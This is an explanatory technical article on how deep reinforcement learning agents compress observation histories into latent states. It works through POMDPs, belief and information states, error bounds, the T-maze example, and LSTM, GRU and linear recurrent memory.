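# How deep reinforcement learning agents form latent states, store memories and choose actions

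## The agent, its observations and the need to remember

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out over many attempts which ways of acting bring in the most reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network with several layers, and training makes many small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections.

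A deep reinforcement learning agent rarely observes everything it needs to choose the right action. A robot's camera shows only the corridor in front of it, and a building may have twenty corridors that look the same. The right action can depend on which corridor the robot is in, and the robot may need to remember what its camera showed a minute ago to tell. The agent's network therefore has to compute actions from both its current input and information kept from earlier inputs.

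### Once round the loop

An agent's experience is divided into episodes (one game, one trip through a maze), and each episode into time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, the full situation outside the agent. The agent usually receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image. The network turns this observation into numbers and combines them with what it has carried over from the previous step to produce a vector of activations, the latent state $z_t$. From $z_t$ the network computes a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, which produces the next observation.

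The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on for ever and favours reaching a reward sooner. One can also read it as a constant chance of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends at each step, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.98$ has a horizon of about 50 steps.

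The rule that assigns a probability to each action is the policy, $\pi$. The value of a situation is the return to expect from it if the agent goes on following that policy. For an agent that can observe the environment state, the definitions are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. $V$ rates a situation, while $Q$ rates an action in a situation. The difference matters in practice, because an agent with accurate $Q$-values for the best possible policy need only take the action with the highest one.

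### When the observation is not enough

If every observation revealed the environment state completely, the agent would face a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so that nothing further back would help. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps this assumption about the environment but takes away the agent's full view of it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, define it by eight components, here with the set of observations written as $\Omega$:

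$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, p_0, T, R, O, \gamma)$$

- $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\Omega$ are the sets of possible environment states, actions and observations.
- $p_0(s_0)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s_0$.
- $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$.
- $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for that transition.
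- $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of observing $o_t$ in state $s_t$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Two different states can produce the same observation and still call for different actions. A policy that looks only at $o_t$ has to treat them alike. The most an agent could possibly use is its history, meaning every observation and action of the episode so far. The history starts with the first observation, $h_0 = (o_0)$, and each step adds the latest action and the observation that follows it:

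$$h_t = (h_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

In a POMDP, the history therefore replaces the state in all the definitions above. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid h)$ and the values become $V^\pi(h)$ and $Q^\pi(h,a)$.

### The T-maze

Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, devised a task that is hard because it demands memory but easy in most other ways. The agent starts at one end of a long corridor, with a T-junction at the other. A sign visible only from the starting cell shows which arm of the T holds the goal, so the agent has to remember what the sign showed until it reaches the junction. Researchers still use the maze. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), for example, tested new memory designs on a corridor of length 75 in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*.

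Lambrechts and colleagues use a version with a corridor of length 50 and four possible observations. In the first cell, the agent observes "Up" or "Down" with equal probability, which indicates the arm that holds the treasure. It observes "Corridor" in each of the next 49 cells and "Junction" in the last. It can move right, left, up or down. The reward is 4 for reaching the treasure, −0.1 for bumping into a wall or entering the wrong arm, and 0 for any other move. Entering either arm ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.98.

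An agent with perfect memory makes 50 moves to the right and then takes the correct turn. The 4 arrives after 50 steps of discounting, so the return from the start is

$$4 \times 0.98^{50} \approx 1.46.$$

Now take an agent that chooses each action from the current observation alone. It can learn to walk right, since "Corridor" always calls for the same move. At the junction it has nothing to go on. Whether it always turns up, always turns down or tosses a coin, it is right half the time, and the best it can expect is

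$$\frac{4 - 0.1}{2} \times 0.98^{50} \approx 0.71.$$

Remembering the sign, which is one bit of information, for 50 steps raises the agent's return by about 0.75, roughly half of the maximum. This gain depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would shrink to about 0.01, so training on that return would give the agent very little incentive to remember the sign.

The junction also shows why values in a POMDP depend on the agent's history. The agent observes "Junction" there however the episode began. If it began with "Up", turning up is worth 4 and turning down is worth −0.1. If it began with "Down", these values are swapped.

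### Squeezing the history into a fixed space

An agent that stored its whole history and consulted all of it at every step would need ever more storage and computation, because each step adds an observation and an action. The number of possible histories grows much faster. In the T-maze, with two possible signs and four possible actions per step, there are $2 \times 4^{50}$ histories after 50 actions, about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. Training could only ever cover a tiny fraction of these. Nearly all the differences between them are irrelevant, because the remembered sign and the current observation are enough for the agent to act perfectly.

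So the agent has to compress. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, treat a wide range of methods as variations on one scheme, in which the agent keeps a summary and updates it from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. For a neural network one can write this as

$$z_t = U\left(z_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ E(o_t)\right).$$

The last action belongs in the formula because it changes what an observation means. Seeing "Corridor" twice in a row suggests that the agent advanced after trying to move right, but that it was blocked after trying to move up. One ideal summary is the belief state, which gives the probability of each environment state given the history. Computing it exactly requires knowing $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent normally doesn't know at the start.

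The formula also maps onto the parts of a typical network. The agents of Bhethanabhotla and colleagues are a good specimen:

- The encoder, $E$, turns the observation into a shorter vector of features. For images it is usually a convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters all over the picture.
- The memory, $U$, merges these features with what the network has carried over. Here it is a recurrent cell, meaning that it keeps a vector of fixed size and updates it at every step.
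- The policy head, a small output network, turns the latent state into action probabilities.
- The value head, another small output network, turns the same latent state into an estimate of the return.

In this design, the recurrent state is a single vector that serves as both the memory and the latent state from which the heads compute their outputs. Other designs store separate past entries and use attention to compute a latent state from them. The heads also vary between designs. For example, Lambrechts and colleagues train networks that output one $Q$-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from some random exploration during training.

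The simplest form of memory, frame stacking, needs no recurrent cell. The agent keeps its last few observations and feeds them to the network together. This method became standard with the agents that made deep reinforcement learning famous. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented a network that learned to play Atari 2600 games from raw pixels, and the deep Q-network (DQN) that followed in 2015 took the last four frames as its input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that frames are stacked because a single frame doesn't show velocity. A still picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but two or more pictures in sequence do.

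Four frames are enough when the missing information can be recovered from the last few observations, but they don't help in the T-maze. At the junction, the agent's last four observations are "Corridor" three times and then "Junction", whatever the sign showed, so this agent also earns 0.71. The stack would have to hold 51 observations to include the sign, and even that would be too few in a longer corridor. In another of Bakker's tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and an input during the first second indicates whether the two controls are swapped. No fixed stack length is enough for this task, because the agent has to remember whether the controls are swapped for as long as it keeps the pole up.

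Some physical quantities can't be recovered from a short window of observations. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues include simulated walking bodies for which the agent receives velocities but no positions. This is the reverse of Atari, where a single frame shows positions but not velocities, and it is harder because the agent must add up velocities over the whole episode to recover a position. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone introduced recurrent memory to Atari by replacing DQN's stack of frames with a recurrent layer that took in one frame at a time. According to Bhethanabhotla and colleagues, the result matched DQN's scores and coped better when observations were incomplete.

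### Weights, memory and the replay buffer

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) argues that the word "memory" covers so many concepts that researchers misjudge what their agents can remember. The word refers to at least three things, which differ in when they change and in what reads them.

The weights hold what the agent has learned over all its training. In the T-maze, this amounts to a general rule to walk right and then turn the way the sign pointed. Training changes the weights by gradient descent on an objective derived from reward. After training, they stay fixed, however many mazes the agent walks through.

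Memory within an episode holds what happened in that episode, for instance that the sign was "Up". In a recurrent network, this memory consists of activations, which change at every step while the weights stay fixed. The agent normally resets it when a new episode begins. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave the recurrent part of the network random weights and trained only the parts around it. In one of their agents, about 790,000 of 1.12 million parameters kept their initial random values. These agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps, so a network can evidently remember facts within an episode even if its recurrent weights are never trained. On most tasks they did about as well as fully trained agents, with modest losses on a few.

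The replay buffer stores past experience for use in training. Each record typically covers one step, with the situation, the action, the reward and what came next, and DQN's buffer commonly holds millions of records. The training program draws random batches from the buffer to compute weight updates. This gets more use out of each record, and it mixes experience from different moments, which, as Murphy explains, makes training more stable. *Neural Episodic Control* (2017) describes DQN's buffer as an elementary form of memory whose contents replay distils into the network. This fairly describes its effect over training, but the buffer plays no part in choosing an action. In the algorithm of Lambrechts and colleagues, for example, the network computes each action from the history of the current episode alone. The program only writes to the buffer during the episode, then reads from it afterwards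 to update the weights.

If a trained agent's weights were scrambled halfway down the corridor, it would reach the junction only by luck. If its recurrent state were wiped instead, it might well walk on, but it could do no better than chance at the turn. Deleting the replay buffer would not affect this episode, and it would affect later ones only if training resumed.

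## What a compressed state must keep

Because a recurrent state has a fixed size, the network must eventually give two different histories the same latent state. From then on, the agent acts the same way after both. In the T-maze, the agent can safely forget that it once bumped into a wall, but forgetting the sign halves its return. Theorists have worked out which histories an agent can safely merge, and the answer depends on whether the latent state has to support only the next action or also later latent states and predictions.

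### The belief state

The classic solution is the belief state, which Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, trace back to work by Åström in 1965. In symbols, the probability it gives to each environment state is

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

An agent that knows the transition probabilities $T$ and the observation probabilities $O$ can update its belief from the last belief, the last action and the new observation:

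$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o_{t+1} \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the new observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. These last two steps are Bayes' rule.

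Suppose the sign in the T-maze is unreliable. Each time the agent looks, the sign shows the correct arm with probability 0.8, independently of earlier looks. Before the first look, the agent gives each arm a probability of 0.5. If it then observes "up" twice, its belief that the treasure is in the upper arm becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94.$$

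If the second look shows "down" instead, the belief goes back to 0.5. The belief depends only on the number of "ups" minus the number of "downs", so ten looks can produce 1,024 different histories but only 11 different beliefs.

The belief is all the agent needs at the junction. If $b$ is the probability that the treasure is up, turning up is worth $4b - 0.1(1-b) = 4.1b - 0.1$ and turning down is worth $4 - 4.1b$. The better turn is worth 3.76 at a belief of 0.94, but only 1.95 at 0.5. The graph of the better turn's value against $b$ is a V. Optimal values in POMDPs are generally convex and piecewise linear like this, and Subramanian and colleagues note that planning algorithms exploit this form.

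With an exact belief state and a correct model of the environment, an agent can predict future observations and compute optimal values for any reward that depends on the environment state, a standard result that Kim (2026) restates in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*. But the agent has to store a probability for every environment state, even where the differences between states don't affect the reward it actually receives. Sinha and Mahajan point out that even approximate updates take a lot of computation for the small computers built into robots.

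Predictive state representations describe the agent's situation by predictions for a set of tests, without using hidden states. Each prediction is the probability of certain observations if the agent takes certain actions. Halfway along the corridor, for example, one test is to walk 25 cells back and observe "Up". For a POMDP with $n$ environment states, the predictions for at most $n$ well-chosen tests determine the predictions for all others. A learning agent can check these predictions against experience, which it can't do with probabilities of states it never observes.

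### Predicting the reward and predicting itself

Most agents can manage with less than a belief state. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as a function of the history, $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, that meets two conditions for every history and every action:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t] \qquad \text{(it predicts the reward)}$$

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) \qquad \text{(it predicts itself)}$$

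Given $z_t$, the rest of the history does not improve predictions of the next reward or the next latent state. Self-prediction alone is not enough because a latent state that never changes predicts itself perfectly, and the reward condition alone covers only the next reward. Together, they ensure that if two histories share an information state, any sequence of future actions, however long, has the same expected rewards after both.

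An agent that acts on an information state loses nothing compared with one that consults its whole history. The proof works backwards from the end of an episode. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, and $z$ predicts it. One step earlier, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the last step. That later value depends only on the next latent state, and $z$ predicts the next latent state too. The same reasoning carries over to every earlier step, and gives

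$$Q^*(z,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z,a] + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(z',a'),$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The history has dropped out of the equation.

If episodes have no fixed end, the argument has no last step to start from. But when rewards are bounded, everything after the first $N$ steps can add at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $N = 500$, that is about 0.002 times the largest reward. The argument for $N$ steps therefore gives the right values with an error that approaches zero as $N$ grows.

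The belief state is one information state, and the complete history is trivially another. Some problems have much smaller ones. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out. At each step the operator can run it, or pay to inspect it and then repair or replace it. The machine's condition when the operator last dealt with it and the number of steps since then are enough for an information state. The operator can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears, but would need the probabilities of wear to compute a belief about its present condition.

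### How small errors add up

A trained network will meet the two conditions only roughly. Suppose that, for every history and action, the reward predicted from $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of the next latent state is within a distance $\delta$ of the true one. Subramanian and colleagues call such a $z$ an approximate information state. Let $\hat V$ be the values computed from these imperfect predictions, and let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes the action they rate highest. Then

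$$\left|V^*(h) - \hat V(z)\right| \le \alpha, \qquad V^*(h) - V^\pi(h) \le 2\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma \rho \delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the best value any policy could achieve. The factor $\rho$ measures how sharply $\hat V$ changes between latent states, on a scale that matches the chosen distance between distributions.

The division by $1-\gamma$ comes from adding up errors. A reward error of $\varepsilon$ at every step contributes

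$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which for $\gamma = 0.98$ is $50\varepsilon$. A state that mispredicts every reward by 0.01 can therefore give values that are wrong by 0.5, even if it predicts itself perfectly. The agent's possible loss is twice as large, 1.0, because the best achievable value may lie 0.5 above the estimate and the agent's actual return 0.5 below it. The best possible return in the T-maze is only 1.46.

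An error has such a large effect only if it recurs. In Sinha and Mahajan's version of the bound, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are discounted averages over all steps, so a reward error of 0.01 that can occur only at the first step lowers the expected return by at most 0.02. Errors in self-prediction can be more damaging than errors in reward, because the range of the values can be up to 50 times that of the rewards. If nothing more is known about the values, the bound for self-prediction errors grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 2,500 at this discount factor.

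These worst-case bounds can be far above the actual loss. Suppose a latent state records the agent's position in the T-maze but not the sign. It predicts its own next value perfectly, so $\delta = 0$. At the junction, its best reward prediction for either turn is 1.95, while the true reward is 4 or −0.1, so $\varepsilon = 2.05$. The bound on the loss is then $2 \times 2.05 \times 50 = 205$, but the largest possible loss is 4.1, from taking the wrong turn. The bound is fifty times too high because it allows for this error at every step, while the agent can make it only once per episode.

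*AURA* (Chen, 2026) reports the same problem in a trained system, a 4,224-byte memory attached to a robot policy. The average one-step error in predicted actions was only 0.0021, but the bound on lost value was 52.69, in a setting where values could differ by at most 10.0. The inequality shows which errors are worth reducing and guarantees optimal behaviour if they reach zero, but it can be useless for predicting how well a particular network will perform.

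### Three levels of compression

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, place a large number of methods on a single scale, according to what their latent states preserve. It has three main levels:

- A value-preserving state merges two histories only if every action has the same optimal value after both. Formally, $\phi(h) = \phi(h')$ implies $Q^*(h,a) = Q^*(h',a)$ for all $a$.
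- A self-predictive state predicts the next reward and its own next value. This is the information state again.
- An observation-predictive state predicts the next reward and the next observation, and the agent can update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. The belief state belongs here.

Researchers have designed training losses for each of these levels. Every observation-predictive state is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive state is also value-preserving, but neither statement holds in reverse.

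Take observation-predictive states. The agent computes its next latent state $z'$ from $z$, $a$ and the new observation $o'$. If $z$ gives the probability of each new observation, it also gives the probability of each new latent state: one adds up the probabilities of all the observations that lead to it,

$$P(z' \mid h, a) = \sum_{o'\,:\,U(z,a,o') = z'} P(o' \mid z, a).$$

To see why the reverse fails, imagine a screen on the corridor wall that plays a film unrelated to the treasure. Each frame depends on the one before, so predicting the next observation requires keeping track of the film. A self-predictive state can ignore the screen completely, since the film affects neither the reward nor anything else in the state. Subramanian and colleagues make this point with an environment of two independent parts, only one of which affects the reward. (Pure static on the screen would not make the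 point. Its probabilities are the same at every step, so there is nothing to track.)

Every self-predictive state is value-preserving, by the same backwards argument given above for information states. The converse is false, and the T-maze will be a counterexample.

Ni and colleagues also describe an even coarser level, which preserves only the optimal action. In the example of the unreliable sign, turning up is worth 3.76 after the looks "up, up". After "up, down", both turns are worth 1.95, so turning up is still optimal. An agent that remembers only the first look and follows it can therefore act optimally after any two looks, and it earns the same average at the junction, 3.18, as an agent that remembers both. But the first agent's latent state can't support correct values, because it merges a situation worth 3.76 with one worth 1.95.

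The reward condition is needed because a state can predict all future observations and still omit something important. Kim stresses that two histories can lead to the same observations but different rewards, as in a T-maze with a one-way corridor. The agent can never return to the sign, so the sign has no effect on any later observation before the episode ends, and a state that predicts only observations could drop it. In the ordinary maze, the agent can walk back and look again, so predicting observations is enough to preserve the sign.

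A state that preserves optimal values and predicts itself doesn't need a separate reward condition. Ni and colleagues prove that one can recover the reward by subtraction:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid z,a] = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(z',a')$$

If the agent bumps into the corridor wall, for instance, it stays where it is. The value of bumping is −0.1 plus the discounted value of the current cell, so subtracting that discounted value leaves −0.1.

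### What the T-maze requires

In the version of the maze with a reliable sign and a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 51 positions, including the starting cell and the junction. With two possible signs, this makes 102 environment states. The levels of compression differ in how many of these states they must distinguish.

| The latent state preserves | Distinctions required in the T-maze | Smallest number of latent states |
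|---|---|---|
| The optimal action | Go right, turn up or turn down | 3 |
| Optimal action values | Position before the junction, sign at the junction | 52 |
| The next reward and its own next value | Position and sign throughout | 102 |
| The next reward and the next observation | Position and sign throughout | 102 |

Before the junction, both signs give the same action values. With $n$ moves left to the junction, the best value is $4 \times 0.98^n$. A value-preserving state has to record the position, because discounting makes each cell worth a little more than the last. It may drop the sign in all 50 cells before the junction, but at the junction it has to distinguish "Up" from "Down" again.

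A recurrent network can't recover the sign once its latent state no longer contains it. The network computes its latent state at the junction from the previous latent state, the last move and the observation "Junction". If the previous latent state doesn't contain the sign, all three are the same in both kinds of episode, so the network has to guess, even though its values were correct throughout the corridor. Correct values for the present situation are therefore not evidence that a recurrent state contains what the agent will need later.

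Self-prediction prevents this failure. At the junction, the reward for moving up depends on the sign, so the latent state there has to contain the sign. In the last corridor cell, moving right leads to one of two latent states, depending on the sign. The latent state in that cell has to predict which one, so it must contain the sign too. The same argument applies to the cell before it, and so on back to the start. More generally, Ni and colleagues prove that an agent can always update a self-predictive state from its previous value, the last action and the new observation, without consulting older observations.

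Unlike a recurrent agent, an agent with a Transformer (a network built from attention layers) can reread its whole history and compute each latent state from stored entries, without building on the previous latent state. In the corridor it can ignore the sign, and at the junction it can read the stored entry for the first cell. The sign may be missing from 49 latent states in a row but still be in memory. If a probe of the latent state finds no trace of the sign in the middle of the corridor, a recurrent agent has forgotten it, but an agent with attention may not have looked it up yet.

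Acting optimally requires much less information than self-prediction does. The agent needs the current observation and one remembered bit, but not its position in the corridor. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a T-maze whose observation is a vector of four numbers: two for the sign, one for "in the corridor" and one for "at the junction". Normally the environment sets the two sign numbers only in the first cell, but in the version with full observations it sets them everywhere, so an agent can act perfectly without memory. These observations still aren't an information state, because "in the corridor, sign up" doesn't reveal whether the next move right will reach the junction. An information state is therefore sufficient for optimal behaviour but not necessary, and a perfect score in this maze doesn't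 show that the agent's network represents its position.

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) distinguishes the passive T-maze, in which the agent starts at the sign, from the active T-maze, in which it must first walk left to find it. In the active maze, the agent must move left from a cell if it has not yet seen the sign, and right from the same cell if it has. Its memory therefore has to distinguish "up", "down" and "not seen yet", so one bit is no longer enough.

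### When the state has lost something

Many practical agents use latent states that are not information states. Frame stacking is a simple example, as Sinha and Mahajan note. When the latent state is an information state, some fixed deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same latent state) is at least as good as any other policy. Otherwise, policies that choose actions at random or change over time can do better.

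For example, imagine a robot in a row of three cells, with its charger in the middle one. The robot starts in the left or right cell with equal probability. These two cells look identical, and each has a wall on the side away from the charger. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.98. Suppose the robot's latent state is just its current observation, so it can't tell the outer cells apart or remember what it has tried.

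- If the robot always moves right, it succeeds at once from the left cell and pushes against the wall for ever from the right cell. Its expected return is 0.5, and always moving left is no better.
- If it tosses a coin at every step, it gets there eventually from either side. The expected return $V$ satisfies $V = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98\,V$, so $V \approx 0.98$.
- If it moves right at the first step and left at the second, it reaches the charger within two steps. Its expected return is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.99$.

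The coin helps because it stops the robot from repeating the same mistake forever. The timetable helps more because the step number replaces the missing memory. If the robot is still moving at step two, its first move must have failed. A robot that remembered its last move could earn the same 0.99 with a fixed rule. Tossing a coin brings no such benefit at the T-junction, because the first turn ends the episode.

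Sinha and Mahajan describe a more extreme case with an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the first cell. Nothing is random, so an agent that follows the right list of actions never makes a mistake, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its return is 10. An agent that chooses using only its current observation has just four fixed deterministic policies, and the best of them has a return of about 4.0. Choosing randomly hardly helps here, but it does help in another of their examples, which has three environment states and no observations. The best fixed policy there takes one of the two actions with a probability of about 0.39.

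They trace these effects to the loss of two properties. The latent state is no longer Markov, meaning that its next value depends on more than its current value and the action. The agent also lacks perfect recall, so it may no longer have information that it used at an earlier step. Its decisions at different steps then resemble those of different teammates who can't fully share what they know.

The same loss affects what an agent learns. Sinha and Mahajan describe a result for Q-learning, which estimates action values step by step from experience. When the latent state is not an information state, the learned values can depend on how the agent behaved while collecting its data. Suppose the robot explores by moving right 90% of the time. Episodes that begin in the left cell end almost at once, while those that begin in the right cell last much longer, so about 90% of the recorded steps come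 from the right cell, where moving left is correct. The learned values therefore favour moving left, with a value of almost 1, but a robot that always moved left would earn 0.5.

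## How a network writes, keeps and reads memory

An agent can remember the T-maze sign until it reaches the junction by keeping it in a recurrent state or in stored entries that it reads by attention. The two designs differ in how they forget and in how easily a new fact can replace an old one.

### The three gates of an LSTM

The plainest recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every step, so a remembered sign has to survive 50 rounds of recomputation. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory, or LSTM. It adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, whose numbers can pass from one step to the next almost unchanged. Three gates control the cell. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from its current input $x_t$ (the encoder's features and the last action) and its previous latent state $z_{t-1}$:

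$$f_t = \sigma\left(W_f[x_t, z_{t-1}] + b_f\right) \qquad \text{(keep)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma\left(W_i[x_t, z_{t-1}] + b_i\right) \qquad \text{(write)}$$

$$e_t = \sigma\left(W_e[x_t, z_{t-1}] + b_e\right) \qquad \text{(expose)}$$

The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network also computes a candidate $\tilde c_t$, the new content it could write, and then updates the cell and the latent state:

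$$\tilde c_t = \tanh\left(W_c[x_t, z_{t-1}] + b_c\right)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad z_t = e_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Most texts call $f_t$ the forget gate, although the network forgets when $f_t$ is low. The other two gates are usually called the input gate and the output gate.

Suppose one number in the cell stores the T-maze sign. In the first square of the maze, the write gate is close to 1, and the candidate is about +1 for "Up" and −1 for "Down". In the corridor, the write gate is close to 0, so each step only multiplies the stored number by the keep gate. At the junction, the expose gate opens and the policy head receives the result.

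A small difference in the keep gate has a large effect over 50 steps. A keep factor of 0.99 leaves $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of the original number, while 0.95 leaves only 8%. The remainder still has the right sign, and the policy head could in principle amplify it. But gates rarely close completely. Suppose the write gate lets through 1% of the candidate at every step, and the candidate in the corridor happens to be +1. With a keep factor of 0.95, these leaks add up to 0.18 by the time the agent reaches the junction. An agent that saw "Up" then has 0.26 in its cell, and one that saw "Down" has 0.11. The gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.15, so modest variation in the leaks between episodes would hide the original sign.

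Because its gates depend on the input, an LSTM can keep a number for a long time and still replace it in a single step. If a second sign appears, a keep gate near 0 erases the old value while a write gate near 1 stores the new one. Training sends gradients back through the same time steps to find weights that open and close the gates at the right moments.

An LSTM's recurrent state consists of both $c_t$ and $z_t$, so a search for its memories needs to cover both. If the expose gate were closed in the corridor, a probe of $z_t$ alone would find no trace of the sign, even though the cell still contained it.

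The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a smaller relative with no separate cell. It has one gate, $u_t$, for both keeping and writing:

$$z_t = (1-u_t) \odot z_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde z_t$$

A second gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde z_t$. To take 30% of its new state from the candidate, a GRU has to drop 30% of the old one. Its state also stays between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM can open its input and forget gates fully and use a cell as a counter that grows beyond that range. A counter would suit the unreliable sign, where the agent needs the number of "ups" minus the number of "downs".

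### Linear recurrences and state-space layers

An LSTM's gates depend on the previous latent state, so a computer has to finish step 49 before it can start step 50. This makes training on long episodes slow. Linear recurrences remove the dependence:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + \phi(x_t)$$

The encoder $\phi$ can be as nonlinear as one likes, but the old state enters only through multiplication by a matrix $A$. State-space layers, such as S4 and S5, and the linear recurrent unit (LRU) belong to this family. Two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form:

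$$A\left(A z + \phi_1\right) + \phi_2 = A^2 z + \left(A\phi_1 + \phi_2\right)$$

A computer can therefore merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This way it can process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds, while an LSTM needs 1,024 rounds.

Linear memories can hold a single fact for a long time. In recall experiments by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to repeat one bit after a delay. The trained LRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 512 steps, compared with up to 128 for the trained GRU and up to 256 for an LRU with random recurrent weights. The nonlinear layers that follow each recurrent layer still need training, which raised the LRU's average return on a set of memory tasks from 0.392 to 0.464 when the recurrent weights stayed random.

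In a fixed linear recurrence, each unit keeps old content at a constant rate. If $A$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda$, an observation from $k$ steps ago counts with weight $\lambda^k$, whatever has happened since. This works for the ordinary T-maze, because $\phi$ can output zero for "Corridor". It works less well if a new sign replaces the old one every ten steps. With $\lambda = 0.99$, three "Up" signs followed by a "Down" give

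$$0.99^{30} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{10} - 1 \approx 1.46,$$

so the memory still points up. With $\lambda = 0.93$, the newest sign always outweighs all earlier ones together. But this choice depends on the timetable. If the signs can be anywhere from one to ten steps apart, a unit that always favours the newest needs $\lambda$ below 0.5, and after ten steps it has kept 0.1% of it. A network could combine many units with different rates to get round this, though training would have to find the combination.

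Newer designs such as Mamba let the matrix depend on the input, $A(x_t)$. The network can then multiply the old content by 0 when a new sign appears, and a computer can still merge steps in pairs. In a single layer of this kind, erasing can't depend on what is already stored. For example, keeping the first sign and ignoring all later ones takes at least two layers.

A belief state follows Bayes' rule, which isn't linear, so it may seem odd that linear memories work at all. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, show that the logarithm of the belief is often linear or nearly so. For the unreliable sign, which is right 80% of the time, take the logarithm of the odds that the treasure is up. Each "up" adds $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ and each "down" subtracts the same amount. Two "ups" give 2.77, which converts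 back to the 0.94 that Bayes' rule gave earlier. More generally, the logarithmic update is

$$w_t(s') = \log \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, e^{w_{t-1}(s)} + \log O(o_t \mid s')$$

If each action moves every environment state to exactly one other state, and no two states to the same one, the sum has a single term, so the logarithm cancels the exponential. The update then only reorders the old numbers and adds a new number to each. A linear memory can do this with one number per environment state, as long as the reordering can depend on the action.

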